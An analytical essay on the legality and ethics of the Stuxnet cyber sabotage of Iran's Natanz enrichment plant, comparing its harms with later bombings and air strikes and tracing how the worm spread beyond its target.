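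If Stuxnet was a use of force that fell short of an armed attack, it was illegal, but Iran could not legally bomb anyone in return. This classification would protect the attacker from lawful retaliation without making the attack right, so Stuxnet's defenders would still need premise 1. It would also protect Iran. Joyner noted that the United States would find it just as hard to claim self-defence after a similar attack, and agreed with a reader that an Iranian reply in kind would be illegal but no more an armed attack than Stuxnet was. The US government cannot easily rely on this classification, because it has long held that any illegal use of force can count as an armed attack. On that view, if Stuxnet was force, Iran could defend itself by force, within the limits of necessity and proportionality.

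A consistent defender of Stuxnet has two options left. The first is to accept a general rule that states may sabotage each other's dangerous programmes without this counting as war. That rule would also let Iran sabotage Israel's reactor at Dimona, and hardly any government with such a programme would accept it. The second is to admit that Stuxnet was force and argue that it had a just cause. Lewis does this in an essay that cites Iran's nuclear violations and its threats against Israel.

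### Imminent threats and distant ones

Stuxnet was not a response to an attack under way, so any just cause has to lie in what Iran might do later. Pre-emption means striking an enemy who is about to attack, while prevention means striking because a threat may arise later. Cook's example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967, when it expected a devastating attack at any moment. The example of prevention is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was meant to head off vague dangers with no particular date. Cook thought a follower of just war theory might accept the first and reject the second, but allowed that another might disagree about both.

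The distinction depends on evidence and time. An army massing on the border is visible and leaves no time to try anything short of force. A state that attacks over a threat still years away is acting on a forecast while it has time to try alternatives, and the people it attacks may never do what it fears.

Some lawyers interpret imminence more loosely. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought a state may act if an enemy has clearly committed itself to an armed attack and waiting would cost the state its last good chance to defend itself. Iran's underground halls made timing a real worry. But Iran had no bomb and, according to the 2007 US intelligence estimate, no active weapons work, so Stuxnet was preventive even by this looser standard.

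John Arquilla, in a Carnegie Endowment volume on cyber conflict, also calls Stuxnet preventive force. He coined the word "cybotage" for it and counts it as force because it did physical damage that commandos could have done with explosives. The best-known precedent for preventive counterproliferation is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi reactor. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned that raid as a violation of the Charter, so it is a poor precedent for anyone who wants to call such force lawful.

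George Lucas, who held a chair in ethics at the US Naval Academy, has made the fullest case that preventive cyber attacks can be right. He set out the subject in an Oxford lecture (Lucas 2011) and developed it in *Permissible Preventive Cyberwar* (Lucas 2014). People object to preventive war mainly because it kills people who have not yet done anything, based on a guess. If a weapon kills nobody and damages only a military target, most of that objection disappears. Roughly, Lucas would allow such an attack if the dispute is grave, if serious efforts to settle it peacefully have failed, and if the weapon hits only justified military targets and does harm in proportion to the threat. Stuxnet is the obvious candidate for an attack of this kind. *The values and moral quandaries of cyber war*, a Christian Century review of Lucas's later book, suggests that Stuxnet's precision could make it one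 of the most ethical weapons yet.

These conditions are hard to apply to Natanz. The plant can also make reactor fuel, so calling it a military target depends on a forecast that Iran would use it to make weapons, and preventive attacks are controversial because they rely on such forecasts.

Dipert had suggested that if a preventive attack is ever justified, it will probably be something like a cyber attack, but also set a high standard of proof. In Dipert's earlier work on pre-emption, a state may strike first only if the evidence makes an enemy attack roughly 90 per cent likely and waiting would probably be very damaging. Dipert thought that if every state followed this policy, deterrence would minimise total damage in the long run. Nobody in 2008 could have put the chance of an Iranian nuclear attack near 90 per cent.

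Denning and Strawser avoid this question by starting from an attack that is already just. They argue that anyone who orders others to pursue a good goal must not impose risk or harm that the goal does not require. A military that is going to carry out a just attack therefore has a duty to use remote cyber weapons if they would work about as well as manned conventional ones. Denning and Strawser add that if a conventional attack would be permissible, a cyber attack that achieves all or some of the same effects arguably is too.

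Denning and Strawser's reasoning can justify Stuxnet only if bombing Natanz in 2009 would have been just.

### A lower bar for force short of war

Michael Walzer, the best-known modern just war theorist, discussed limited measures such as blockades and no-fly zones in a 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*. Dipert cites the passage for the claim that force short of war is still force and therefore prohibited. But Walzer also thought these measures were so different from war that they needed their own theory, somewhat more permissive than the theory of war. Philosophers call this theory *jus ad vim*, the justice of using force. Jenkins thought it was the best framework for Stuxnet. In *Just Short of Cyberwar*, Al Lewis proposes a version for cyber conflict that includes preventive force, and he uses Stuxnet as a case study.

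Everyday morality supports the idea that less harmful force needs a less serious cause. You may shove a thief to get your bicycle back, but not shoot him. War needs the gravest cause because it kills large numbers of people and nobody can predict where it will end. A limited act that breaks machines might need less, perhaps only that a state has repeatedly broken its inspection agreements. Iran's secrecy about Natanz would then count as part of a just cause, with no need to show that an attack was imminent.

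Jenkins suggested that Stuxnet might be an extra-judicial way of enforcing Resolution 1696, in which the Security Council demanded in 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment. But the Council never authorised force to back up the demand, so a state that used force to enforce it could not claim the Council's authority for doing so.

A lower threshold for sabotage could also be very low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Iranian bomb would do 1,000 units of harm, an air raid 100 and sabotage one. If planners weigh only expected harm, and either method would remove the danger, the raid is justified when the chance that Iran will otherwise do the harm is above 10 per cent, and sabotage when it is above 0.1 per cent. By that standard almost any serious weapons programme would be a legitimate target. The real threshold for Stuxnet would be higher, because it delayed Iran by months rather than removing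 the danger, but the calculation still leaves out whether Iran had done anything wrong.

Sabotage needs a just cause even when it does little harm. The philosopher Helen Frowe has argued that a separate theory of limited force is redundant, because the ordinary rules of necessity and proportionality already adjust to the size of the harm. If Frowe is right, defenders of Stuxnet can fairly say that a smaller attack needs a smaller wrong to justify it, but they still have to say what the wrong was.

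### Whether Iran had given cause

Pillar accepted Iran's right to its nuclear programme, which Iran bases on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, states that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Iran says this includes enrichment. Pillar added that even the feared weapons programme was of a kind that Israel, the United States and seven other countries think they are allowed to have.

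By 2009 Iran's claim was weaker than this suggests. The treaty right depends on peaceful use, which members accept inspections to prove, and Iran had hidden Natanz and defied the Security Council. But even if Iran lost its right to run the centrifuges, other states did not thereby gain permission to destroy them, just as neighbours may not damage the car of someone whose licence is suspended. Australia's position lists three grounds that make force lawful: consent, Security Council authorisation and self-defence. Stuxnet had neither consent nor authorisation, and it would count as self-defence only on a very broad reading.

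The uncertainty about Iran's intentions partly favours sabotage. The invasion of Iraq was justified by claims about weapons that did not exist, and a vast number of people died because of that mistake. If Stuxnet had been a mistake, it would have destroyed only some centrifuges. But a government will probably make more mistakes if they have few consequences and can be kept secret. Before the Iraq war, the American government at least had to present its evidence to the Security Council, where others could challenge it, whereas nobody had to do that for Stuxnet.

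The requirement of last resort is just as hard to satisfy. Iran had already suspended enrichment once, during talks with the Europeans. After it resumed, the Bush administration refused to join the talks until Iran stopped again. In October 2009, while the later payload was apparently running in the centrifuge halls, Obama's diplomats were negotiating a deal for Iran to send most of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. Iran's leaders backed out. Supporters of sabotage can reasonably say this showed how little talking achieved. But a government that is still negotiating cannot claim to have exhausted negotiation, and a secret attack during the talks would hardly have encouraged Iran to trust an offer.

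Sanger's sources seem to have thought of Stuxnet as a last resort, apparently meaning the last thing to try before bombing. Even if the sabotage did hold back an Israeli raid, as Arquilla thinks it may have, that justifies it only as a way of restraining Israel, and Iran was not responsible for Israel's plans. For those who reject preventive war, the best remaining hope of justifying Stuxnet is the lower standard for limited force, which can help only if the sabotage did as little harm as its defenders believe.

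## Less harmful than what? Sabotage and air strikes on the same plant

Premise 3 is that sabotage harms far fewer people than a strike does and stays on its target. When Lewis and Langner first argued this, nobody had bombed Natanz, so they had to guess what a strike would do. Attackers have since set off explosives at the plant and struck it from the air. Sabotage has been much less harmful, but only because the air strikes were part of wars that killed thousands of people elsewhere. No attack of any kind is reported to have killed anyone at Natanz itself.

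### Five attacks on one plant

Early on 2 July 2020 a fire and explosion damaged a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Some Iranian officials suspected cyber sabotage, but a Middle Eastern intelligence official told The New York Times that somebody had planted a bomb. On 11 April 2021 a second explosion destroyed the power supply to the centrifuges. Centrifuges can break when they lose power suddenly, and the head of the Iranian parliament's research centre suggested that the blackout had damaged several thousand of them. American and Israeli officials also called this a cyberattack at first. Iran concluded that the attackers had hidden explosives in equipment it had sent abroad for repair. Most accounts blame Israel, which has not confirmed its involvement.

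Both explosions were apparently kinetic strikes, but like Stuxnet, they were secret, fairly small and aimed at machinery. Iran's atomic agency said that the 2021 blast caused no casualties or pollution. So the use of code alone probably doesn't explain why Stuxnet's harm was low, since a carefully placed bomb did about as little harm to people.

The air strikes began on 13 June 2025, when Israel destroyed the above-ground pilot plant, which held about 1,700 advanced centrifuges. World Nuclear News' *Grossi updates IAEA board on situation at Iran's nuclear sites* reports that Israel also destroyed the substation, the main power building and the backup generators, so the underground halls lost power again. On 22 June the United States dropped two of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Natanz. The same night it struck Fordow, a more deeply buried enrichment plant, and the uranium processing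 complex at Isfahan.

Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, records that the American strikes on the three sites injured at least 11 civilians. The figure comes from the head of the Iranian Red Crescent, who said that nobody had died and that seven of the 11 had left hospital. Nobody has published a breakdown by site. Airwars had no evidence that the injured were civilians but presumed they were, as the law of war requires in cases of doubt. Some may have been relief workers stationed nearby.

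Israel's attack on the pilot plant released dangerous material. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* describes alpha radiation, which mainly harms people who inhale or swallow its source, and toxic contamination from uranium hexafluoride. Both seem to have stayed inside the site. Iran reported no rise in radiation outside Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan, according to UN News' *Iran-Israel crisis* (2025).

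Estimates of the delay varied even more than they had for Stuxnet. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects them. The US Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at "maybe a few months", according to an official who described its classified report to CNN. The Pentagon later said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching again within months.

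In March 2026 the United States and Israel attacked the plant again. Arab News' *IAEA confirms entrances to Iran’s Natanz enrichment plant were bombed* (2026) reported that the IAEA had confirmed from satellite images that they had hit the entrance buildings. The underground hall survived, but nobody could get into it. Press reports described a further American strike with bunker-busting bombs on 21 March. Afterwards the agency again found no radiation leak, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA says no radiation leaked from Natanz* (2026).

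| | Stuxnet, 2007–2010 | Explosion, July 2020 | Explosion, April 2021 | Air strikes, June 2025 | Air strikes, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at the site | None known | None known | None, according to Iran | None from the US strikes, according to the Red Crescent; no toll known for Israel's | No toll known |
| Injuries at the site | None known | None known | None, according to Iran | At least 11 in the US strikes on three sites (Airwars) | No toll known |
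| Damage | About 1,000 centrifuges by the usual estimate, perhaps nearer 500 | Centrifuge assembly building | Power supply; perhaps several thousand centrifuges | Pilot plant and power supply destroyed; underground halls probably badly damaged | Entrance buildings; underground hall cut off |
| Delay | Probably some months, perhaps a year | No agreed estimate | About seven months to restore most older cascades | From a few months to many years | Unknown |
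| Chemical or radiation release | None reported | None reported | None, according to Iran | Contamination inside the site (Arms Control Association) | None detected, according to the IAEA |
| Iran's response | Tighter security; inspectors kept their access | New plant dug into a nearby mountain | Enrichment raised to 60 per cent; limits on inspectors | Missiles at Israel and a US base; no inspectors at bombed sites | Missiles and drones across the region, in response to the wider war; still no inspectors at bombed sites |

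Code still does somewhat less harm than air strikes at the plant itself. The 2025 strikes contaminated part of the plant and put people in hospital, and luck or early evacuation may explain why the toll was not worse. Stuxnet was fairly safe for the staff because the gas in a running centrifuge is at very low pressure, so a broken machine tends to suck air in rather than spray gas out. But its makers were breaking fast-spinning machines in halls where people worked, so they must have accepted some risk of injury.

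Bombing is much riskier at a working reactor than at an enrichment plant, where the uranium is only weakly radioactive. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* reports that Iran told the IAEA a projectile fragment had killed a worker at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. It describes the strike, in early April 2026, as the fourth such incident near the plant in recent weeks. Radiation levels did not rise, but a direct hit on the reactor could have spread radioactive material over a wide area.

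### Deaths in the wider wars

The twelve-day war of June 2025 killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, according to both the government and HRANA, a US-based group of Iranian human rights activists. Almost none of those deaths happened at nuclear sites. Israel also attacked missile launch sites and military leaders, and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

The war that began on 28 February 2026 was far deadlier, though counts of the dead differ by a factor of two. HRANA had documented 3,636 deaths in Iran by 7 April, including 1,701 civilians, at least 254 of them children. It thought many more soldiers had died than it could confirm. Iran's judiciary gave a similar total of 3,519 on 22 June, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD ve İsrail'in İran'a saldırılarında 3 bin 519 kişinin hayatını kaybettiği açıklandı* (2026). Hengaw, a human rights group based in Norway, estimated 7,650 deaths,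 most of them military.

That war lasted just over 15 weeks before a preliminary peace deal in June, according to The New York Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026). The bombing continued after the deal. Iran's health ministry counted 50 people killed and more than 500 injured in American attacks between 6 and 18 July, according to Press TV's *Iran says 50 killed, more than 500 injured in recent US attacks* (2026).

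In November an Iranian official gave a much higher total, which Press TV's *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026) reported as the toll of both wars. Subtracting the roughly 1,000 deaths of 2025 leaves about 6,000 for 2026, some 2,500 more than officials had acknowledged by July. Press TV is Iranian state media, and the government has an interest in a high figure for children. But the new total is closer to Hengaw's, so the earlier official figures may have left out many soldiers.

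Many people died outside Iran too. Iranian attacks and the fighting around them killed 73 people in Israel and 23 American service members, and Lebanon's health ministry counted 4,386 dead there. Some of the deaths in Lebanon might have happened without a war over Iran, since Israel and Hezbollah were already enemies.

A defender of air strikes can object that this comparison is unfair. The 2026 war began with the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which is not necessary to close an enrichment plant. On the same day, according to several independent investigations, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 156 people, 120 of them pupils. That was a failure of discrimination, but it happened far from any nuclear site. The defender would compare Stuxnet with a limited raid, such as the American one of 22 June 2025, which killed nobody, or Israel's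 1981 raid that destroyed the Osirak reactor, which killed 11 people and did not start a war.

But the American bombers flew in after nine days of Israeli attacks, which had damaged the air defences around Natanz, among other targets. Iran also had missiles that could reach Israel and American bases, so anyone planning a raid had reason to attack the launchers as well. The harm done by a "limited" strike therefore depends on how well the target country can defend itself and hit back. Iraq could do little of either in 1981. The American raid on Iran killed nobody, but it took place on one night of a war that killed more than 1,000 people, and that total is the fairer figure to compare with Stuxnet.

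### What Iran did about inspectors

Inspectors kept their access to Natanz throughout the Stuxnet attack, so outsiders can estimate how many centrifuges broke. After the explosion of April 2021, Iran restricted their access to the plant, citing security. After the strikes of June 2025, a new Iranian law barred cooperation with the IAEA until the country had assurances that its facilities and scientists would be safe.

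Seventeen months later the agency had still not returned to any of the bombed sites, and its inspectors had seen only Bushehr since the bombing. In August 2026 Iran's atomic chief said that inspections would have to wait for an agreed protocol for wartime conditions (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In November Iran said that it could not even discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack (Liechtenstein, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

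The agency has therefore lost track of the material that matters most. Before the war Iran had produced more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Davenport notes is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can confirm where it is now. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day Israel attacked. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

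Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) reported that in June 2026, after three months of war, the IAEA's assessment of the programme had hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the second war achieved nothing, because an agency that can't visit the sites has little new to report. Without that access, nobody can check whether bombing gained Israel and the United States months or years.

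Bombing put more machines at risk. The Arms Control Association lists 102 cascades in the underground plant at Natanz shortly before the 2025 strikes, 83 of them running, while Stuxnet seems to have broken about six cascades' worth of centrifuges. If most of the 102 are wrecked, the strikes did far more damage than the worm. But a government that bombs to keep a rival from getting a weapon also needs to know whether the rival is building one, and that became much harder to find out after June 2025.

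Sabotage can also drive a programme deeper underground. After the 2020 explosion, Iran began digging a new site into a mountain about a mile south of Natanz. Analysts estimate its depth at 80 to 100 metres, possibly too deep for America's largest conventional bombs to reach, and inspectors have never been inside.

### Whether sabotage replaced a strike

The harm Stuxnet avoided counts in its favour only if somebody would otherwise have bombed Iran. The best evidence that it replaced an Israeli raid is that Israel reportedly asked for bunker-busting bombs in 2008, and no air strike hit Natanz for the next 17 years.

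Recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015 count against this. In them, the former defence minister Ehud Barak said that he and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had wanted to attack Iran's nuclear sites in 2010, 2011 and 2012. He said the attacks did not happen because the army was not ready in 2010, two ministers had doubts in 2011 and the timing clashed with a joint exercise with American forces in 2012. He did not give Stuxnet as a reason, though he may have kept quiet about a secret operation, and politicians often exaggerate how close they came to acting. Still, the two men most likely to order a strike apparently went on wanting one while the worm was breaking centrifuges and for two years after its discovery.

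Perhaps sabotage only postponed the strike. Postponement is valuable if something makes the strike unnecessary in the meantime, and the 2015 nuclear agreement might have done that. It capped enrichment at Natanz at 3.67 per cent and let inspectors monitor the plant around the clock, but the United States left the agreement in 2018. By the time Israel and the United States bombed the plant, it was much larger than in 2009, had better centrifuges and was a harder target. Iran had also acquired a stock of highly enriched uranium and more missiles to fire back.

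Killings also accompanied the sabotage. Between January 2010 and January 2012 assassins killed four Iranian scientists, and most accounts attribute the murders to Israel. On 29 November 2010, the day President Ahmadinejad admitted that Iran had had trouble with some centrifuges, bombers on motorcycles killed the physicist Majid Shahriari in Tehran and wounded another scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi. Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, killed in January 2012, worked at Natanz, and Iran renamed the plant after him. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work, was shot dead in November 2020. Israeli strikes killed Abbasi in June 2025.

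Anyone who counts the wider wars against bombing should also count these killings against sabotage, at least if the same government was behind both. That adds five deaths to the sabotage side, far fewer than the wars caused. But the killings weaken the idea that code replaced violence. Israel seems to have used code, bombs and murder together. On the first day of the 2026 air war, it hacked a popular Iranian prayer app and sent users messages urging soldiers to defect.

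Sabotage may even have made a strike more likely. The explosion of April 2021 came days into talks in Vienna on reviving the nuclear agreement. Iran responded by raising its enrichment from 20 to 60 per cent, and four years later the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that the American strikes had aimed to bury the 60 per cent uranium. Other events had also pushed Iran towards higher enrichment, including the American withdrawal in 2018 and the murder of Fakhrizadeh, which led parliament to order enrichment to 20 per cent. The attackers in 2021 used explosives, but Iran announced its response while officials were still describing the incident as a cyberattack, so a worm would probably have provoked the same response.

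### The cheap option and the number of times states use it

Critics of sabotage also object that a cheap, bloodless weapon is easier to use. A president who would never order an air raid over a doubtful threat might approve a worm that the victim may not notice. There would then be more attacks, each with some risk of starting a war, so the total harm could grow even though each attack is mild.

A rough formula, which counts only deaths, helps to test this. Let K be the number of people a strike would kill, and p the chance that sabotage averts that strike. Let s be the number of people the sabotage itself kills, W the number who would die in a wider conflict, and q the chance that sabotage starts one. Sabotage is better only if the deaths it is likely to prevent outnumber the deaths it is likely to cause:

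p × K > s + q × W

In a hypothetical case, a strike would kill 500 people, sabotage would kill one, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the sabotage starts a conflict that kills 5,000. The expected deaths from sabotage are 1 + 0.02 × 5,000 = 101, of which 100 come from the small risk of war. Dividing 101 by 500 gives about 0.20, so sabotage is better only if it has more than about a one in five chance of averting the strike.

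The objection about frequency is a claim about p. If a government uses sabotage only when it would otherwise have bombed, and the sabotage always replaces the strike, then p is 1, and each operation saves 500 lives and causes 101 expected deaths. Now suppose the weapon is so convenient that the government uses it ten times, and only one of those uses replaces a strike. The ten operations together still save 500 lives, but they cause 1,010 expected deaths. With these numbers, sabotage saves more lives than it is expected to take only if the government carries out at most four operations for each strike it averts.

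A defender of sabotage can reply that a strike might also start a wider conflict. If it had a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the expected deaths from bombing would rise from 500 to 1,500, and p would need to exceed only about 0.07. This is a good reply in the case of Iran, which Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025 and again eight months later. Both air campaigns immediately became wars, and the second suggests that governments do not find it hard to repeat a bombing campaign.

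The condition is harder to meet if sabotage may only postpone a strike. If sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of delaying the strike, and the delay has a 30 per cent chance of making the strike unnecessary, then sabotage has only a 15 per cent chance of averting it for good, which is too low to meet the condition with the original numbers.

The record from Iran suggests that s, the direct toll, was close to zero for Stuxnet, though sabotage of other targets, such as a power grid or a chemical works, could be much more dangerous to people nearby. The record also gives a realistic range for K. The American raid of 22 June 2025 killed nobody, the twelve-day war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, and the 2026 war killed somewhere between 3,500 and 7,700 there. If K is 1,000, p must exceed about 0.10, but if K is 6,000, the threshold is only about 0.02. Nobody can cleanly separate K from W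 here, because the strikes and the wars came together.

The record gives little evidence about q, the chance that an attack starts a war. None of the three covert attacks on Natanz started a war within the following year, but three attacks would pass without one 94 per cent of the time if the true chance were 2 per cent each time, and 73 per cent of the time if it were 10 per cent. Adding the five killings makes eight provocations without a war, which a 10 per cent risk would produce 43 per cent of the time. The difference matters because, with K at 500, a 10 per cent risk brings the expected deaths from sabotage to 501, and then even a certainty of averting the strike would not be enough to offset them.

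We have only one case from which to estimate p. The estimate must also be a net figure, because sabotage can provoke the other side and make a strike more likely, as the events of April 2021 may have done. To justify Stuxnet by the strike it prevented, its defenders would have to show that somebody had a serious plan to bomb Natanz and that the worm was the reason nobody carried it out. The Israeli request of 2008 is decent evidence of a plan. The evidence that the worm stopped it is much weaker, and Barak's account suggests other causes.

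## Control of effects and the spread beyond Natanz

Another part of premise 3 is that sabotage stays confined to its target. As far as anyone knows, Stuxnet broke machinery only at Natanz, but the worm spread to about 100,000 computers, almost none of them involved in enriching uranium. Whether this spread counts against the premise depends on what happened on those computers, and people discussing Stuxnet often don't distinguish between different outcomes.

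An infection is the presence of an attacker's code on a machine without the owner's consent. A malfunction is a failure to work as the owner intends, such as a crash that a restart fixes. Damage is a lasting loss, such as a broken rotor, erased records or an injured worker. A computer can carry an infection for years without malfunctioning, although its owner may still have to pay to have it removed.

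### How far the worm spread

Infected computers tried to contact two control servers, through which the attackers could send them new code. On 20 July 2010 Symantec began monitoring this traffic. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. About 60 per cent of the computers were in Iran, 18 per cent in Indonesia, 8 per cent in India and fewer than 2 per cent in the United States.

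Symantec's count left out every machine that could not reach the internet, and many computers that run industrial plants cannot. Symantec also stopped seeing new infections in Iran on 22 August, probably because the country had blocked traffic to the servers. Other companies got different results. Figures from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, showed 86,000 infected systems in India and 34,000 in Indonesia, far more than in Iran (The Register, 2010). Antivirus companies usually count what their customers' software detects, so their totals partly reflect where they have customers. The true number could be well above 100,000.

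Nearly all of the 100,000 infected computers belonged to bystanders, including most of the 60,000 or so in Iran. The infected computers there included machines at ordinary industrial firms, and a clerk at an Iranian steelworks had as little to do with centrifuges as a clerk in Jakarta.

### How it got out

American officials told The New York Times that the worm had escaped by accident. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) reports that an error in a new version let it spread to an engineer's computer while that was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer left Natanz and went online, the worm did not detect that its environment had changed and began copying itself around the world. One official told Obama that the Israelis seemed to have modified the code, and Vice-President Joe Biden also blamed them, but Sanger could not establish who had made the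 mistake. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2012), Sanger said the newspaper had at first supposed that intelligence officials released the worm on the internet deliberately, hoping it would get into the plant.

Langner argues that the officials' story cannot be true. An infected controller holds only the payload. The part of the worm that makes copies stays on ordinary Windows computers, so a laptop could not have caught the worm from a controller. The worm also could not send itself to random machines over the internet. It could spread only between computers on the same network or through files that people exchanged on USB sticks. Schneier reports in *Another Stuxnet Post* that the software engineer Larry Constantine made the same point about the internet.

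According to Langner, the attackers relied on contractors to carry the worm into Natanz, because the control computers there had no internet connection. They infected companies whose engineers worked at the plant and waited for someone to bring the worm in. But those engineers also took the same laptops to other clients. Langner imagines one contractor infecting a cement plant, where other contractors pick up the worm and take it to their own clients. Eventually someone logs in to a distant office through a remote link that makes two networks behave as one, and the worm spreads across a continent.

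Each copy of the worm kept a log of the computers it had passed through, and these logs support this account. Symantec collected 3,280 copies and traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Liam O Murchu of Symantec concluded from the logs that every infection had begun outside Natanz, as Grooten (2014) reports in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*. Kaspersky Lab's *Stuxnet*, published in November 2014, identified the five organisations. Four were industrial automation companies, and the fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's IR-1 centrifuge.

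The worst spread began on 23 March 2010 at Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan. A month later the worm reached a network that Kaspersky's researchers think belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which does business with dozens of other firms. Within two or three months it had infected thousands of systems, and by July it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. The version that started this chain accounts for 69 per cent of the infections that Symantec traced.

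This evidence contradicts most of the officials' story. The logs show the worm at Iranian companies in June 2009, a year before the supposed accident. An engineer may still have carried a copy out of Natanz, but that copy would have added to a spread already under way. Langner's argument rules out only the jump from a controller, and the 12,000 traced infections are only about an eighth of Symantec's total. Sanger's sources also seem to have misdated another event. They said that a version released after the worm's discovery in the summer of 2010 disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but the IAEA's cameras had recorded workers removing about that many by that spring.

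### Whether the attackers accepted the spread

Kaspersky's researchers agree with Langner about the route, but they blame errors or design flaws for the wider spread and write that the attackers lost control. Langner thinks the attackers expected the spread and accepted it. The worm sent each infected computer's name, address and basic configuration to the control servers whenever it could reach them. The computers at Natanz were isolated and could not connect to those servers, so the attackers must have planned for infections elsewhere. Langner adds that these reports would have been useful to the attackers, because they could reveal the contractors' other clients and perhaps secret nuclear sites.

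Symantec found that the 2007 version of Stuxnet could spread only through the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. The 2009 version had more ways to spread, and the 2010 versions had more still. Langner attributes this to the attackers losing physical contact with whoever had carried the worm into Natanz for them. The attackers would have expected a more contagious worm to travel further, though not necessarily to 155 countries. Symantec thought they may have regarded the outside infections as necessary for reaching the target.

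Many just war theorists accept the doctrine of double effect, under which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a great enough good, but not to harm an innocent person in order to achieve that good. If the officials were right, the infections in Indonesia were an accident caused by the attackers' carelessness, whereas if Langner is right, they were a foreseen side effect. The attackers deliberately infected the five Iranian companies, however, as a means of getting into the plant.

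Suppliers to a secretive nuclear programme are less clearly innocent than an infected office in Indonesia. But one of the five companies, Control Gostar Jahed, was not on a sanctions list, and Kaspersky's researchers think the attackers chose it for its links with Iran's largest oil, metal and energy businesses. The further a company was from the enrichment work, the harder it is to argue that its own conduct made it a legitimate target.

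### Whether they could have called it back

When his advisers told him about the escape, Obama asked, "Should we shut this thing down?" According to Sanger, he decided to continue because nobody knew how much the Iranians had learned about the code and the attack still seemed to be working.

Langner argues that the attackers could never have shut Stuxnet down. They could stop sending new versions, but the worm had no way to remove its malicious code from a controller. Engineers would have had to reload every infected controller from a clean computer, and they would have done so only if the attackers had called Natanz or Tehran to tell them. In August 2010 Iran cut the connection to the control servers, and after that the worm ran entirely by itself.

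His argument is weaker for the office computers where most of the infections were. Symantec found an uninstall routine in the worm's code, and the attackers could send instructions through their servers to any infected machine that was online. They could perhaps have cleaned many of those machines in the weeks before security companies took an interest in the servers. No published account suggests that they tried, and doing so would have drawn attention to an operation they still hoped to continue.

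A pilot can turn back until the bomb is released, and the bomb's effects are over within moments, but a worm's effects go on for months while its makers learn what it is doing. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack on discovering that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A government that releases a worm it cannot recall can no longer obey that rule, so it ought to be more certain beforehand about the harm to civilians. According to Sanger, Obama feared damage outside the plant and questioned his advisers about it, and they gave hedged answers. By then the worm had been spreading for a year.

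### The safeguards

The makers did build limits into the code:

- Before either payload acted, it checked that it had found a controller set up in exactly the way its makers expected at Natanz. If the setup did not match, it did nothing.
- An infected USB stick could pass the worm to three computers, after which the worm deleted itself from the stick.
- The worm would not infect any computer whose clock showed a date after 24 June 2012.

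The check on the plant's configuration did most to prevent harm, because infection led to damage only where the configuration matched. The check depended on detailed knowledge of Natanz, which the attackers had spent months collecting. According to Control Global's *Siemens Updates News on Stuxnet Virus* (2010), Siemens, which made the controllers, said that the code could in theory influence operations in a very specific plant configuration, but that nobody had yet verified this in tests or in practice.

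The copying limit still allowed the worm to spread widely. If each infected computer passes the worm to exactly three others, the tenth round infects 3¹⁰ = 59,049 computers and brings the total to 88,573, which is about as large as the actual outbreak. The limit also applied only to USB sticks, and the worm could spread across a local network without them. Symantec found that most of the chains it traced ran from one computer to only one other. It thought the limit partly explained this, but the small number of copies it had recovered probably explained more.

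The expiry date came three years after the 2009 version appeared and two years after its discovery. It stopped new infections but did not remove existing ones or undo changes the worm had made.

### Harm outside Natanz

Fifteen Siemens customers reported finding the worm in their plants between mid-July and late August 2010, about a third of them in Germany. According to DW (2010), they included operators of power stations and chemical plants. Siemens knew of no case in which the worm had disrupted production, and said that customers had removed it every time. ICS-CERT, the US government team that handles threats to industrial control systems, repeated those findings in its advisory *Stuxnet Malware Mitigation* (2010).

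Siemens had a commercial interest in reassuring its customers and could count only those who came forward, but nobody has since identified a plant outside Natanz that Stuxnet damaged. According to SecurityWeek, the oil company Chevron found the worm on its network in 2010 and dealt with it without incident, though a Chevron manager doubted that the US government "even realized how far it had spread". Iranian officials admitted that it had infected some workers' personal computers at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and Eugene Kaspersky, the founder of Kaspersky Lab, has said that it got into a nuclear power plant in Russia. Neither case seems to have affected a reactor.

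Farwell and Rohozinski were more pessimistic in early 2011. They wrote that Stuxnet had clearly damaged property outside Iran, perhaps seriously in some cases, and mentioned an Indian satellite. But they gave no source for the satellite example and did not distinguish between infecting a computer and damaging it.

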